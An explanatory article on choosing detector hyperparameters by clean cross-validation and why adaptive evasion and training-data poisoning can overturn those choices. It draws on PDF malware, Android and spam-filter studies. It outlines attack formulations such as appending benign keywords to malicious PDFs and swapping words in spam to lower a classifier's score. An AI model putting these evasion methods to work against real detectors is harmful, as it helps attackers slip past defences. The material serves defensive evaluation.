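# Tuning detectors by cross-validation on clean data, and what it leaves untested when attackers adapt

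## Detectors, their hyperparameters and the attacks they face

In computer security, a detector is a classifier that gives each input a score and flags the input as malicious when the score passes a threshold. Spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion monitors often work this way, as do newer filters that look for hostile instructions hidden in text meant for a language model. The detector learns most of its internal numbers from labelled examples, but someone has to set its hyperparameters before training starts, such as how heavily to penalise a complicated model. People usually choose these by trying many values and keeping whichever performs best on data held back from training. Those data are nearly always clean, meaning that they contain benign and malicious samples as collected, with no changes made to evade that detector. Attackers do make such changes once a detector starts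 blocking them, and the setting that performs best on clean data may or may not work well on the altered samples.

### From a PDF file to a score

Malicious PDF files are a convenient example because researchers have been attacking and defending PDF detectors for more than a decade. PDFs are also now the most common malicious attachment in phishing campaigns, according to *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

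A PDF is a collection of numbered objects that refer to one another, and keywords beginning with a slash describe what each object does. /JavaScript marks script code, /EmbeddedFile marks an attached file, and /OpenAction marks an action the PDF reader should perform as soon as the user opens the document. In the malicious file that Liu and colleagues analyze, the first object contains /OpenAction and points to another object holding a script, so opening the file runs the attacker's code. No single keyword proves that a file is malicious, and many benign documents contain JavaScript, so defenders train a classifier on many features instead of blocking every file that contains a certain keyword.

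*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) divides such a detector into three stages. A parser pulls the relevant material out of the file, feature extraction converts it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a classifier turns the list into a score. A simple set of features is the number of times each keyword occurs. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) uses these counts for about 100 keywords. Each file is then a point x in a space of about 100 dimensions, and the classifier is a function g(x) on that space, high where malicious files cluster and low where benign ones do.

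### Where to put the threshold

The detection rate is the share of malicious samples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign samples that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, and a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, so a detection rate is uninformative without the false positive rate. The standard practice is to choose a false positive rate, such as 0.5%, find the threshold that produces it, and report the detection rate at that threshold.

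False positives are the first concern because benign inputs usually far outnumber malicious ones. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a detector that catches 99% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Among 10,000 benign inputs and 100 malicious ones, it would raise 100 false alarms and 99 correct ones, so an alert is more likely than not to be false. At the 0.07% false positive rate that Liu and colleagues report for their PDF detector on their baseline dataset, the same traffic would produce seven false alarms.

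Many malware tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 3.2 million files. Its baseline detector catches 94.48% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Arp and colleagues warn against using test data to set the threshold, since an operating point that looks ideal there can be hard to reproduce on live traffic.

PDF detectors have long done well on clean data. Maiorca and colleagues gathered the published results of seven of them, and six caught between 93% and 99.8% of malicious files with low false positive rates. The seven used different datasets, so the figures can't be used to rank them, but they do show that little room for improvement remains. When all the candidates in a hyperparameter search score this high, clean data can do little to distinguish them.

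### The support vector machine

Much of the early work on evasion used the support vector machine (SVM), whose behaviour depends mostly on two hyperparameters. The linear version gives each keyword a weight and scores a file by g(x) = w·x + b, the weighted sum of its keyword counts plus a constant. The boundary g(x) = 0 is a flat surface with malicious files on one side and benign files on the other. Many such surfaces might separate the training files, and the SVM picks the one farthest from the nearest file. That distance is the margin, and a wider margin generally means fewer errors on new files.

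Real samples overlap, so training has to tolerate some files inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, give the standard form of the problem, which is to minimise

½ w·w + C (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every training file i. Here yᵢ is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a benign one, and ξᵢ, the slack, measures how far file i violates the margin. Making the first term small widens the margin. Making the second small reduces the violations. C sets the exchange rate between the two. With a large C, violations are expensive, and the SVM accepts a narrow margin in order to get more of the training files right. With a small C it keeps the margin wide and lets some training files fall on the wrong side. A small C therefore means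 strong regularisation, the general term for any pressure that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

A flat boundary is often too crude, and kernels are the way round it. In place of weighing keywords, the SVM compares the new file with the training files:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b

The kernel k measures how similar two files are. Training gives an αᵢ of zero to every file that is correctly classified and lies outside the margin, and the remaining files are the support vectors. A file's score rises with its similarity to malicious support vectors and falls with its similarity to benign ones. No αᵢ can exceed C.

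The most common choice for k is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two files. The kernel equals 1 for identical files and falls towards 0 as the distance grows; gamma (γ) determines how fast. If two files' counts differ by one on each of four keywords, the squared distance is 4, and their similarity is 0.96 when γ is 0.01, 0.67 when γ is 0.1, 0.018 when γ is 1, and effectively zero when γ is 10.

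When gamma is small, each support vector influences the whole space, and the boundary is smooth and nearly flat. As gamma grows, that influence shrinks to the vector's immediate surroundings, and the boundary can break up into islands around individual training files. If gamma is too large, no value of C can prevent overfitting, according to *RBF SVM parameters*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn. Far from all the training data, every kernel term approaches zero and the score approaches the constant b. If an attacker alters a file enough to move it there, the verdict depends on b rather than on any nearby example.

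Other kinds of detector have other hyperparameters. The EMBER2024 baseline is an ensemble of decision trees, and Joyce and colleagues trained it for 500 rounds, with 64 leaves per tree and at least 100 samples per leaf. They took these values from an earlier benchmark and left the tuning to others.

### Cross-validation and grid search

K-fold cross-validation estimates how well a detector with a given C and gamma will do on files outside the training set. The defender splits the collected samples into k parts, trains the detector on k − 1 of them, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. The estimate is the average of the k test scores. With 1,000 files and k = 5, each round trains on 800 files and tests on the other 200.

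Grid search runs this procedure for every combination of listed values and keeps the one with the best score. The values usually go up by powers of ten, and the range suggested in scikit-learn's documentation, 10⁻³ to 10³, is normally enough. The documentation's worked example, on a small dataset of iris flowers, tries 13 values each of C and γ. Each of the 169 pairs is scored on five random splits, a method similar to five-fold cross-validation, which takes 845 training runs. The best pair is C = 1 and γ = 0.1, with an accuracy of 0.97.

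Good pairs of C and gamma in that example lie along a diagonal, because a larger C can make up for a smaller gamma. For some values of gamma, raising C beyond a certain point changes nothing, and the documentation suggests settling such ties in favour of the smaller C, which usually trains faster. That is sensible when the task is classifying flowers, as it is in the example. But if the same rule is used to tune a detector, training time decides between settings that might differ a good deal in how easily an attacker can evade them.

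Clean validation means choosing hyperparameters only by their score on clean held-out data. It assumes that the inputs a detector receives in use will follow the same distribution as the samples collected beforehand. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) reject this assumption for any system with an intelligent opponent.

### The evasion attacker

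In an evasion attack, the attacker changes a malicious input after the detector has been trained, so that the detector classifies it as benign. Attacks on the training data are a separate problem, called poisoning. To simulate an attack, researchers specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An attacker can evade detection by getting the score just under the threshold, but Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender could undo such an attack by moving the threshold slightly. They instead assume an attacker who wants the lowest score available, so that the detector is wrong with high confidence.

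An attacker with perfect knowledge knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained function g. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier but not g, and so collects similar files, trains a substitute detector on them and attacks that, hoping that whatever fools the substitute will also fool the original. If the real detector answers queries, the attacker can use its answers to label the substitute's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls attacks with full knowledge white-box, those with little or none black-box, and those in between gray-box.

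Most criminals know far less about a detector than the assumption of perfect knowledge grants them. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation. Assuming perfect knowledge is still useful because it gives a lower bound on the detector's performance under attack. If the simulated attacker finds the best possible change, no less informed attacker with the same means can do more damage. The assumption also spares the defender from relying on secrets that may leak. However, the bound holds only if the simulated attacker does find the best change, since a weak simulated attack makes any detector look strong.

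Capability comes down to what the attacker can change and by how much. The attack budget, written d_max, is the largest change the attacker can make, in some stated measure. The measure ought to track what a change costs. A spammer who rewrites too many words no longer has a sales pitch, and a bloated PDF takes longer to send and infects fewer machines, as Biggio and colleagues note in their work on support vector machines. The PDF format adds a constraint of its own. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, whereas adding objects is easy, because the format lets anyone append a new version of the document to the end of the old one. Keyword counts can therefore go up but not down, and the budget is the number of keywords added. Put together, the attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves

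minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰

where d adds up the differences in keyword counts.

Suppose a linear detector gives a file a score of 1.2, flags anything at or above 0, and has a weight of −0.2 on a keyword common in benign documents. Each added copy of the keyword lowers the score by 0.2. Six copies bring it to exactly 0, where the detector still flags the file, and a seventh lets the file evade detection. An attacker who adds only this keyword therefore needs a budget of at least seven.

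Using seven keywords takes an attacker almost no effort, and the same might be true of seventy. The budget is an assumption about how much effort an attack takes, and no one knows the right figure, so it makes sense to test a range of budgets.

### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and the security evaluation curve

A static attack set is a fixed collection of attack samples made without reference to the defence under test. EMBER2024 includes a challenge set that defenders can use as one. It contains 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first, but that at least five unrelated products detected a month or more later. On the ordinary test set, the benchmark's PDF classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious PDF above a randomly chosen benign one 99.1% of the time. When the malicious files are the challenge set's 805 PDFs, the figure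 drops to 90.7%, so wrong orderings become roughly ten times as common. These files evaded other products and nobody built them to beat this classifier, so the result puts no limit on how far an attacker who targeted it could lower the figure.

An adaptive attack is designed and tuned against the particular defence it faces. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger attacks, and it asks for evaluation against strong adaptive attacks. The habit is hard to change, and when Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences, they found that more than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. A later guide, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), rates a week spent reading their list of pitfalls and an older guide to malware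 experiments above any amount of additional tuning.

The security evaluation curve plots the detection rate against the attack budget. The threshold is set on benign files and stays fixed, so the false positive rate is constant along the curve. At budget zero, the curve gives the detection rate on clean data. The rate falls as the budget grows, and it falls more slowly for a more secure detector. For their PDF detectors, Biggio and colleagues instead plot the share of malicious files missed at a 0.5% false positive rate, so their curves rise as the budget grows from 0 to 50 added keywords.

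Two settings of C and gamma could both detect 98% of malicious files at budget zero, but at a budget of ten keywords one could still detect 90% and the other only 20%. A grid search on clean data would score them equally and might well select the second because it trains faster. Clean validation measures detection only at budget zero, which leaves open how well that result predicts detection at larger budgets.

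## Running the hyperparameter search on clean data

Even without an attacker, if information about the held-out files leaks into training, the detection rate measured in a grid search will be higher than the detector will ever reach in use, and the search may pick the wrong setting. Most of the procedure below is meant to prevent such leaks.

### From raw samples to a threshold

The defender first sets aside a test set, perhaps a fifth of the samples, and doesn't use it until everything else is final. Arp and colleagues recommend doing this as early as data collection. Any experiment that uses the test set, even a preliminary look at which features seem useful, gives the detector information it wouldn't have in practice. The defender runs the whole search on the remaining samples, called the development set.

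The defender next sets up a grid of values for C and gamma that increase by powers of ten. An evenly spaced grid from 0 to 1,000 would include almost no values below 1. If the best pair lies on the edge of the grid, the defender should extend the grid past that edge and search again.

Gamma multiplies a squared distance, so its useful range depends on the units of the features. If one PDF contains 3,000 objects and another 200, that difference far outweighs any difference in keywords that occur once or twice. Defenders therefore rescale each feature, for example to run from 0 to 1. They must compute the minimum and maximum from the training folds alone and apply them unchanged to the fold left out. Any other step that learns from the data must also use only the training folds. Arp and colleagues often found researchers computing tf-idf weights, which give more weight to words that appear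 in few documents, over the entire dataset before splitting it.

Leaks through scaling are usually small, but leaks through feature selection can be large. Suppose a defender has 100 files and 10,000 features that are pure noise, and keeps the 20 features that best match the labels across all 100 files. Those 20 match the labels by chance, including in the held-out files, so cross-validation will give a good score to a detector that does no better than guessing on new files. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that cross-validation can't measure the effect of selection done outside the folds. The remedy is to repeat the selection in every round, using only that round's training folds. Many libraries have a pipeline object that chains scaling, selection and the classifier, and refits all of them in each round.

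The defender scores every pair of C and gamma, selects one, and refits the detector with it on the development set. Next, the defender has to set the threshold using benign files that the refitted detector has not trained on, because scores on training files look better than scores on new ones. One way is to hold back some benign files from the refit. With 20,000 held-back files and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the defender puts the threshold where 20 files score above it. With only 1,000, a single unusual file would determine the threshold. The defender then runs the detector on the test set only once and reports the result.

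### A small worked grid

The table shows five-fold cross-validation results for six settings. The numbers are invented, and each is the percentage of malicious files detected at a 1% false positive rate.

| C | γ | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 93 | 95 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 94.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 94 | 97 | 96.0 | 1.2 |
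| 100 | 0.01 | 96 | 97 | 95 | 94 | 97 | 95.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 94 | 97 | 96 | 93 | 96 | 95.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 97 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 97 | 96.4 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 96 | 98 | 95 | 92 | 97 | 95.6 | 2.3 |

The setting C = 10 and γ = 0.1 has the highest mean, 96.4. Its standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of folds, 1.5/√5, or about 0.7. The one-standard-error rule treats every setting within that distance of the best mean as a tie and picks the simplest. Three settings meet the cutoff of 95.7. Of these, C = 10 with γ = 0.01 has the smallest γ, and neither of the others has a smaller C, so the rule selects it. Its clean score is 0.4 points below the best.

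The rule is only a convention. The five training sets overlap, so the fold scores aren't independent, and *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) cites a proof that the variance of k-fold cross-validation has no unbiased estimator. Much of the spread in the table also comes from differences between folds rather than settings, since every setting does worst on fold 4. A defender who cared only about clean detection could reasonably keep the winner, which equals or beats the simpler setting in every fold. Because there are three near-ties, a defender who also cares about evasion can choose on other grounds, such as a score on simulated attacks.

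### Scoring for rare attacks

Many grid searches score hyperparameters by accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right. Accuracy is a poor choice for a detector because, if 1 input in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate.

Arp and colleagues show that, on more balanced data, accuracy can stay high while the detection rate falls sharply. They trained Drebin, an Android malware detector based on a linear SVM, on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app markets. When they replaced the malicious apps with ones from Google Play, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. On the first dataset, Drebin had partly learned to distinguish between the app markets, and the address play.google.com was among its five strongest signs of a benign app.

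A score that averages over all thresholds, such as the area under the ROC curve, can also mislead. That area is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious sample above a random benign one. Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, with a linear SVM about one-eighteenth its size. The areas were almost equal, at 0.984 and 0.986, but at a false positive rate of 2.9% the network found 81.8% of the vulnerable snippets and the SVM found 96.3%. The search should therefore score each setting by its detection rate at the false positive rate planned for deployment.

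The rarer the attacks, the lower the false positive rate has to be. Suppose a mail gateway handles a million inputs a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms are real. Another setting detects only 70% of attacks but has a false positive rate of 0.01%. It raises 70 true alarms and about 100 false ones, which a small team could check by hand. A search that scores settings at a 1% false positive rate might never find that setting. The same arithmetic applies to filters that guard language models.

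Unlike the detection and false positive rates, precision (the share of alarms that are real) depends on the proportion of malicious samples in the folds. The first of these detectors would have a precision of 99% on a dataset where half the samples are malicious.

### Families, near-duplicates and time

Standard cross-validation assigns samples to folds at random, which works when samples are independent. Malware samples usually aren't, because malware writers release many variants of the same program. With five random folds, a file that has one near-duplicate in the collection will have that duplicate in its training folds about 80% of the time. For a family of 25 variants, the chance that all of them land in the same fold is less than 1 in 10^16. Random folds therefore test the detector almost entirely on new members of families it has already seen, rather than on new families.

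Grouped folds fix this by keeping each family, with its near-duplicates, in a single fold. The resulting score can be too pessimistic, since real traffic also contains plenty of malware from known families. Splitting the data by date comes closer to the real mixture, because the later samples contain old and new families in the proportions in which they appeared.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the split between training and test data affects detection scores. It reran two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Under ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) of 0.91, and MaMaDroid had 0.83. Training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the following two years lowered the scores to 0.58 and 0.32.

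TESSERACT sets three conditions for a fair split. Every training sample must be older than every test sample. Within each test period, the benign and malicious samples must come from the same dates, or a classifier can tell them apart by the Android version they were written for. The share of malware in the test data must match the share in the field, which the paper estimates at about 10% for Android apps. MaMaDroid's headline F1 score of 0.99 came from data that were 86% malware.

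A time-ordered split can also change which candidate scores best. On this dataset, Drebin and a deep neural network using the same features scored similarly in ten-fold cross-validation. Over the two years after training, the network averaged 0.64 and Drebin 0.58, although Drebin was ahead for the first few months. A time-ordered split can presumably change the ranking of two gamma values as well.

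Pendlebury and colleagues also built time into tuning. The setting they tuned was the share of malware in the training data, which they varied by thinning out the benign apps. They split the training period into an earlier part for training and a later part for validation, divided the later part into N time slots, and scored each candidate by its area under time:

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

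where f(k) is the performance in slot k and the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. If a detector's F1 score is 0.8 in the first month, 0.6 in the second and 0.4 in the third, its AUT is (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. The same method works for C and gamma. After choosing a pair, the defender refits on the whole development set, including the most recent months. Periodic retraining helps only so much, and classifiers may still perform unevenly over time, according to an extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024).

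### Choosing the best of many scores

Even with perfect folds, the winning score overestimates the setting's true detection rate on average. Suppose 20 settings all have a true detection rate of 95%, and each cross-validated score misses it by an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 96.9%, even though the winning setting is no better than the others. In a real grid, neighbouring settings make similar errors, so the overestimate is smaller, but it grows with the number of settings and with the noise in each score.

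Cawley and Talbot call this over-fitting in model selection. If G(θ) is the true performance of setting θ and g(θ) is its estimate from a finite sample, the expected squared error of the estimate splits into two parts:

E[(g − G)²] = (E[g] − G)² + E[(g − E[g])²]

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If an estimate is one point too low for every setting, the settings still rank in the right order, so this kind of bias doesn't harm the search. Variance does harm it, because the setting that looks best changes from one sample to the next.

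They demonstrated this by giving a classifier more hyperparameters. Both versions used an RBF kernel, one with a single gamma and the other with a separate gamma for each feature. The second version is equivalent to the first when all its gammas are equal, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training samples and 13 features, the second version had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the single gamma. The single gamma had significantly lower test error on most of the 13 datasets, and the separate gammas did better on only one.

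Nested cross-validation removes the optimistic bias from the reported score. An outer loop splits the data into folds and holds out each one in turn. An inner loop runs the entire search, including scaling, feature selection and the choice of C and gamma, on the remaining folds. The outer loop then scores the winner on the held-out fold, which played no part in choosing it, and the average of these scores is the estimate. The search may choose different settings for different outer folds, which is fine because the estimate describes the whole tuning procedure. To get the final detector, the defender runs the search once more on all the data. The iris grid of 169 pairs needed 845 training runs, and nesting it inside five outer folds raises that to 4,225, plus five refits.

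Cawley and Talbot compared nested cross-validation with the common shortcut of tuning once on all the data and then cross-validating the chosen setting. The shortcut gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, even though they tuned only two hyperparameters. The gap ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points and was statistically significant on all but two datasets.

A defender who has set aside a large test set doesn't need nesting, since that set already measures performance on data the search didn't use. Nesting is more useful when data are scarce. It doesn't correct for duplicates or dates unless both loops keep duplicates in the same fold and split the data by date. A gap of about one point is small compared with the difference Pendlebury and colleagues found when they put the data in date order, so for most malware detectors, how the folds are built probably matters more than whether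 the search is nested.

### How common the mistakes are

Arp and colleagues had two reviewers check each of the 30 security papers in their survey for ten kinds of mistake. Data snooping, meaning the use of information in training that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73% of the papers, and sampling bias in 90%. Every paper had at least three kinds of mistake, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. Tuning on the test set was hard to count because some papers did not describe how the hyperparameters were chosen. When the reviewers weren't sure, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt, so the true figures may be higher.

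Pendlebury and colleagues cite ten malware studies that used k-fold cross-validation. They also count their own earlier work among the Android research that had not tested detectors under realistic conditions.

Language models have brought new ways of making the same mistakes. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that either used language models for security or studied the models' own security. They found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them. Five of the pitfalls, including data leakage, each affected more than a fifth of the papers. In one experiment, they leaked 20% of the test data into fine-tuning, and the F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. A defender can keep test data out of fine-tuning, but the model's pre-training data may already include it, and developers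 often don't disclose what the pre-training data contains.

### Two searches in practice

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for SecML, a Python library for studying attacks on classifiers, tunes an SVM and then attacks it. The data are 1,100 artificial two-dimensional points in three clusters, with 1,000 for training and 100 for testing. The search uses three-fold cross-validation, scores by accuracy, and tries C = 0.01, 0.1 and 1 with γ = 10, 100 and 1,000. It selects C = 0.1 and γ = 100, and the resulting classifier gets 99 of the 100 test points right.

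The tutorial fits its scaling on all 1,000 training points before making the folds, which leaks a little information between folds but hardly matters with data this simple. The test points play no part in the scaling or the search. When the tutorial attacks the tuned classifier, a change of 0.1 on features that run from 0 to 1 is enough to evade it. The tutorial attacks only the classifier trained with the winning hyperparameter pair, so it doesn't show whether another pair with a similar score would have been harder to evade.

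Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues deliberately used a simple hyperparameter search on clean data in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (January 2026). They wanted to know whether attacks designed for a neural network also work on older image classifiers. These classifiers use histograms of oriented gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each part of an image, rather than the pixels themselves. The researchers altered images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, to fool the neural network VGG16, then gave the altered images to four older classifiers.

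They tuned those classifiers by five-fold grid search on clean features, with no outer loop. For the kernel SVM, they tried C = 0.1, 1 and 10 and selected 1. They explained that nested cross-validation wasn't worth the extra computation because they wanted to measure how far accuracy fell under attack, not to get the best possible accuracy on new images. This reasoning is sound within its limits, since nesting corrects the search's score and their results don't depend on that score.

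The clean accuracy that the researchers used as the baseline for these drops is a bigger problem. The kernel SVM's accuracy was 33.4% in cross-validation, but its reported clean accuracy with the same features is 74.3%. For the linear SVM, the two figures are 41.3% and 42.0%. The kernel SVM's gap probably arose because the researchers trained the final models on the full dataset and then scored them on the same images, which a kernel SVM can partly memorise and a linear one mostly can't. Under the stronger of two attacks, the kernel SVM's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, a relative drop of 58%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the attack altered images the model had memorised, so it's hard to say how much the attack would reduce accuracy on new images.

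The broader finding, that the attacks carry over, is better supported. With changes of at most 4/255 of the pixel range, accuracy fell by 16.6% to 59.1% in relative terms in every case. An attack that took a single large step did more damage than one that took ten small steps in all 32 combinations of classifier and feature settings, although the ten-step attack was stronger against VGG16 itself. The researchers suggest that the extra steps exploit details peculiar to VGG16. They chose their hyperparameters on one version of the features and reused them for the other seven, and they didn't test whether a different C would have changed the damage.

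### When the data are not clean

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the development set. Detectors often learn from samples that outsiders supply, such as emails that users report as spam, and an attacker can add poisoned samples to them. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, studied how such poisoning affects the choice of regularisation.

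The classifier was logistic regression, a linear model, trained to separate pairs of image classes such as handwritten zeros and eights. The attacker knew everything about the system and could replace up to 35% of the 5,000 training images with poisoned ones. The regularisation hyperparameter was λ, and increasing λ has the same effect as decreasing C.

With the regularisation strength λ chosen by five-fold cross-validation on clean data, test error rose sharply once the training set was poisoned, as it did with no regularisation. A very large fixed λ limited the damage but made the classifier too crude when there was no attack. The best results came from choosing λ again after the poisoning, using a small set of trusted images for validation. The λ selected this way rose with the share of poison and then levelled off. Test error increased only moderately, and with no poison the classifier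 did about as well as an unregularised one.

Ordinary cross-validation can't make this adjustment because it draws its training and validation folds from the same collection. The poison ends up in both, and a setting that fits the poison may score well. A defender who suspects poisoning should therefore validate on samples whose origin is certain, even if there are only a few hundred. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used 500 trusted samples for two datasets and 1,000 for the third. Adding more trusted samples did not always improve results, partly because their attacker could also see these samples and used them to design the poison.

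A small validation set makes the search noisier. When Cawley and Talbot tuned a classifier on random validation sets of 64 samples, the results ranged from severely underfitted to severely overfitted. With 256 samples, the selected values clustered much more tightly around the true optimum. When there are few trusted files, it makes sense to keep the grid coarse and tune only one or two hyperparameters.

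## What a clean validation score guarantees, and what it does not

If the defender has avoided all of these mistakes, so that the samples are clean, nothing leaks between folds and the validation set is large, there is a mathematical guarantee about the setting the search selects. The guarantee holds only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the collected samples, and an attacker who adapts to the detector violates that condition.

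### The guarantee on clean data

The guarantee is easiest to see with hold-out validation, which uses a single split. The defender trains the detector under N candidate settings on one part of the data, measures each one's error rate on p held-out samples, and keeps the setting with the lowest. If the held-out samples are independent draws from the distribution that future inputs will follow, each measured error rate is an average over p independent trials. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that such an average differs from the true error rate by more than a given amount.

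With 169 candidates and 10,000 held-out samples, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured error rate is within 2.1 percentage points of the true one. In that case, the selected candidate's true error rate is at most 4.2 points above the best candidate's, and usually much closer. Trying ten times as many candidates raises this limit only to 4.7 points, because it grows with the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

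Statisticians call such a bound an oracle inequality, since it compares the winner with the choice of an imaginary oracle who knows which candidate is best. *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2007) derives one for hold-out selection from a finite collection of candidates. Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle (2017), in *Cross-validation improved by aggregation*, prove another for a method in which several random splits each select a classifier and the selected classifiers vote. With one split, their method is ordinary hold-out. On average over random samples,

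winner's excess error ≤ 3 × (best candidate's excess error) + 29 c^(1/(α+2)) log(eN) / p^((α+1)/(α+2))

Excess error is the error beyond that of the Bayes classifier, which flags an input when its true probability of being malicious is at least one half. Even this ideal classifier makes errors where the classes overlap. The constants c and α describe how rare ambiguous inputs are, and a larger α means fewer inputs with nearly even odds. (This α is unrelated to the αᵢ in the SVM formula.) When α is 0, the last term shrinks like 1/√p, and for large α it shrinks almost like 1/p.

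The constants in the inequality are very loose. With 169 candidates, 10,000 held-out samples, c = 1 and α = 0, the last term is about 1.8, although no error rate can exceed 1. The inequality is more useful for showing how quickly the extra error from choosing among candidates falls as the validation set grows.

K-fold cross-validation is harder to analyse because its rounds aren't independent. Its theoretical properties are still poorly understood, according to *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (2025). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls the standard procedure a heuristic that has no theoretical guarantees but is fairly robust in practice.

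*A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) gives a partial result for choosing between two candidates. It covers the case where the excess error of the worse candidate shrinks like n^(−a) as the number of samples n grows, with a below 1. Under the paper's other assumptions, the probability of picking the better candidate then approaches 1 if the held-out part grows faster than n^a. Five-fold cross-validation meets this condition because it always holds out a fifth of the samples.

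The oracle inequalities above apply to the plain error rate, but a detector needs a good detection rate at a low false positive rate. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to the detection rate at a threshold fixed in advance, but p is then the number of held-out malicious samples. With 500 such samples, the bound grows from 4.2 points to 19. So even without an attacker, a clean search on a small malware collection gives only a weak guarantee.

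### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the guarantee

The guarantee depends on what Biggio and colleagues call the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*. They argue that it fails against an intelligent adversary because nobody can predict how many attacks a classifier will face or of what kind. Ordinary drift also breaks the assumption, as the time-ordered tests on Android apps showed. Old data give some idea of how fast drift proceeds, but an attacker's next change need not resemble the last one.

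They model malicious inputs in use as a mixture of altered and unaltered samples. If a is the altered share, D₀ the detection rate on unaltered samples and D₁ the rate on altered ones, then the detector catches

(1 − a) D₀ + a D₁

of all malicious inputs. Clean validation estimates D₀. Take the two settings from the earlier example, which both detect 98% of unaltered files but 90% and 20% of altered ones. If attackers alter a tenth of their files, the overall rates are 97.2% and 90.2%. If they alter half, the rates are 94% and 59%. When few attackers adapt, the clean score is therefore a reasonable guide, but blocking unaltered files gives the remaining attackers a reason to alter theirs, and a rises.

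Collecting more data doesn't solve this. The attacker looks for the change that most lowers the score g(x), so the altered files depend on g, and g depends on the hyperparameters. If the defender picks a different gamma, the attacker sends different files. The defender therefore can't sample from the future distribution before choosing the hyperparameters, because that choice helps determine the distribution.

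The defender can wait for the new attacks, label them and retrain. The training data then resembles what the detector faces until the attackers adapt again. Biggio and colleagues describe spam filtering and malware detection as arms races of this kind. They recommend simulating likely attacks before deployment, which slows the arms race without ending it because attackers then need more time and skill for each step.

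### Clean rankings that change under attack

Biggio and colleagues compared eight spam filters: a linear SVM and logistic regression, each with 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. They used the first 20,000 emails, by date, from a public collection, half for training and half for testing. For the SVMs, they chose C by five-fold cross-validation on clean training emails.

The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and could change a limited number of words per email, by inserting words typical of legitimate mail or disguising words typical of spam. The best attack against a linear filter is to rank all words by the size of their weights and go down the list, inserting each missing word that has a negative weight and disguising each word present that has a positive one, until they reach the limit on changes.

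All eight models performed very similarly on unaltered emails, so a designer looking only at clean results could have picked any of them. Under attack, their performance fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every budget. But with 30 to 50 words changed, depending on the model, every spam email in the test set got through at any false positive rate up to 10%.

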